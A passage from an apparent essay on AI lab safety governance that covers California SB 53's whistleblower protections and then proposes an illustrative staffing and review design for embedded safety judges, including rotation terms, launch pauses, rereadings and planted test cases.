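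California's *SB 53* is a binding law that protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their own superiors or a colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors every quarter. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway. This helps an employee contest a suspicious performance review, because her manager has to justify it.

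The limits are considerable. To report a danger that breaks no rule, she needs reasonable cause to believe there is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Four odd transcripts would probably not qualify. Reporting anonymously would also do little to hide her identity if only she and one colleague have read them. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the law covers only people employed under Californian law and that the meaning of "covered employee" is unclear. Legislators removed contractors from the protections before the bill passed, according to a California Assembly analysis.

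Most of these rules help a person who believes something is wrong, but none requires a company to check whether its safety staff's judgment has changed since they arrived.

### A design for twelve people

Suppose a company has four model teams, each with three embedded safety staff. On each team, two build safeguards and one judges whether models are safe enough, so the company has eight builders and four judges. The figures below are invented, but they show roughly where the costs fall.

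Product managers review the performance of the builders, whose filters someone else can test. A lead in the central safety function reviews the four judges and reads their files, including records of searches that found nothing. The lead writes each rating before seeing the host team's comments and uses those comments only to correct facts.

Judges move after a fixed term, while builders can stay as long as they like. A new judge starts with half of her predecessor's knowledge of the system and catches up steadily over six months, losing the equivalent of 1.5 months' work. The two judges also overlap for a month, so each change uses up 2.5 person-months.

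| Judges' term | Changes a year | Person-months lost a year | Share of the judges' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 | 10 | 21% |
| 2 years | 2 | 5 | 10% |
| 3 years | 1.3 | 3.3 | 7% |
| 5 years | 0.8 | 2 | 4% |

Two years seems a reasonable guess, but nobody knows how quickly judgement shifts. To help find out, both judges separately read the same 40 old files during the month of overlap, and the lead compares their verdicts.

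When a new judge takes over, most of the knowledge lost is unwritten, such as which test tools crash or why the team abandoned a design last spring. The eight builders keep much of it, but she will be hearing it from people who want the launch, so she also needs to see the original safety limits. Otherwise she will take the last accepted rate of disabled logging as normal.

A safety reviewer can pause a launch for five working days without anyone's permission, and the head of safety can extend the pause. Only the chief executive can overrule a pause. They must do so in writing, and the board's safety committee must receive their decision and the reviewer's objection before the model ships. If four teams each launch six times a year and reviewers pause one launch in eight, the pauses add up to 15 working days a year, not counting extensions. Keeping an older, already tested version ready to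 launch instead would make each pause less disruptive.

**Sampling.** In the first section's example, the well-informed reviewer cleared 830 cases, of which 20 were real problems, and the captured reviewer cleared 860, of which 50 were. A perfect second reader who reread 300 cleared cases from each would expect to find about 7 misses by the well-informed reviewer and 17 by the captured one, a difference that random variation would rarely obscure. Real second readers make mistakes too, so the company would need to sample more cases or have a third reader settle disputes.

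Planted cases distinguish a good judge from a captured one at least as well as rereadings do, with a sixth of the reading. If each judge unknowingly receives 50 known problems a year, about one a week, the good judge should flag around 40 and the captured one around 25. But planted cases have to look real, and a judge may be strict with an unfamiliar file and lenient with one from a friend. The design therefore uses 50 planted cases and 100 rereadings per judge. Preparing a planted case takes two hours and a rereading takes half an hour, so the total is 600 hours a year, or about four person-months.

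With the two-year terms, the whole arrangement takes around nine person-months a year for a group of twelve, or three-quarters of one salary. It also takes some of the lead's time and delays launches. Some second readers should come from outside the company, because employees may be loyal to the company as well as to their team. Rereading can't reveal a hazard that nobody looked for, so each judge also spends one week a quarter searching another team's model for hazards, without a list of tests or a launch date of her own.
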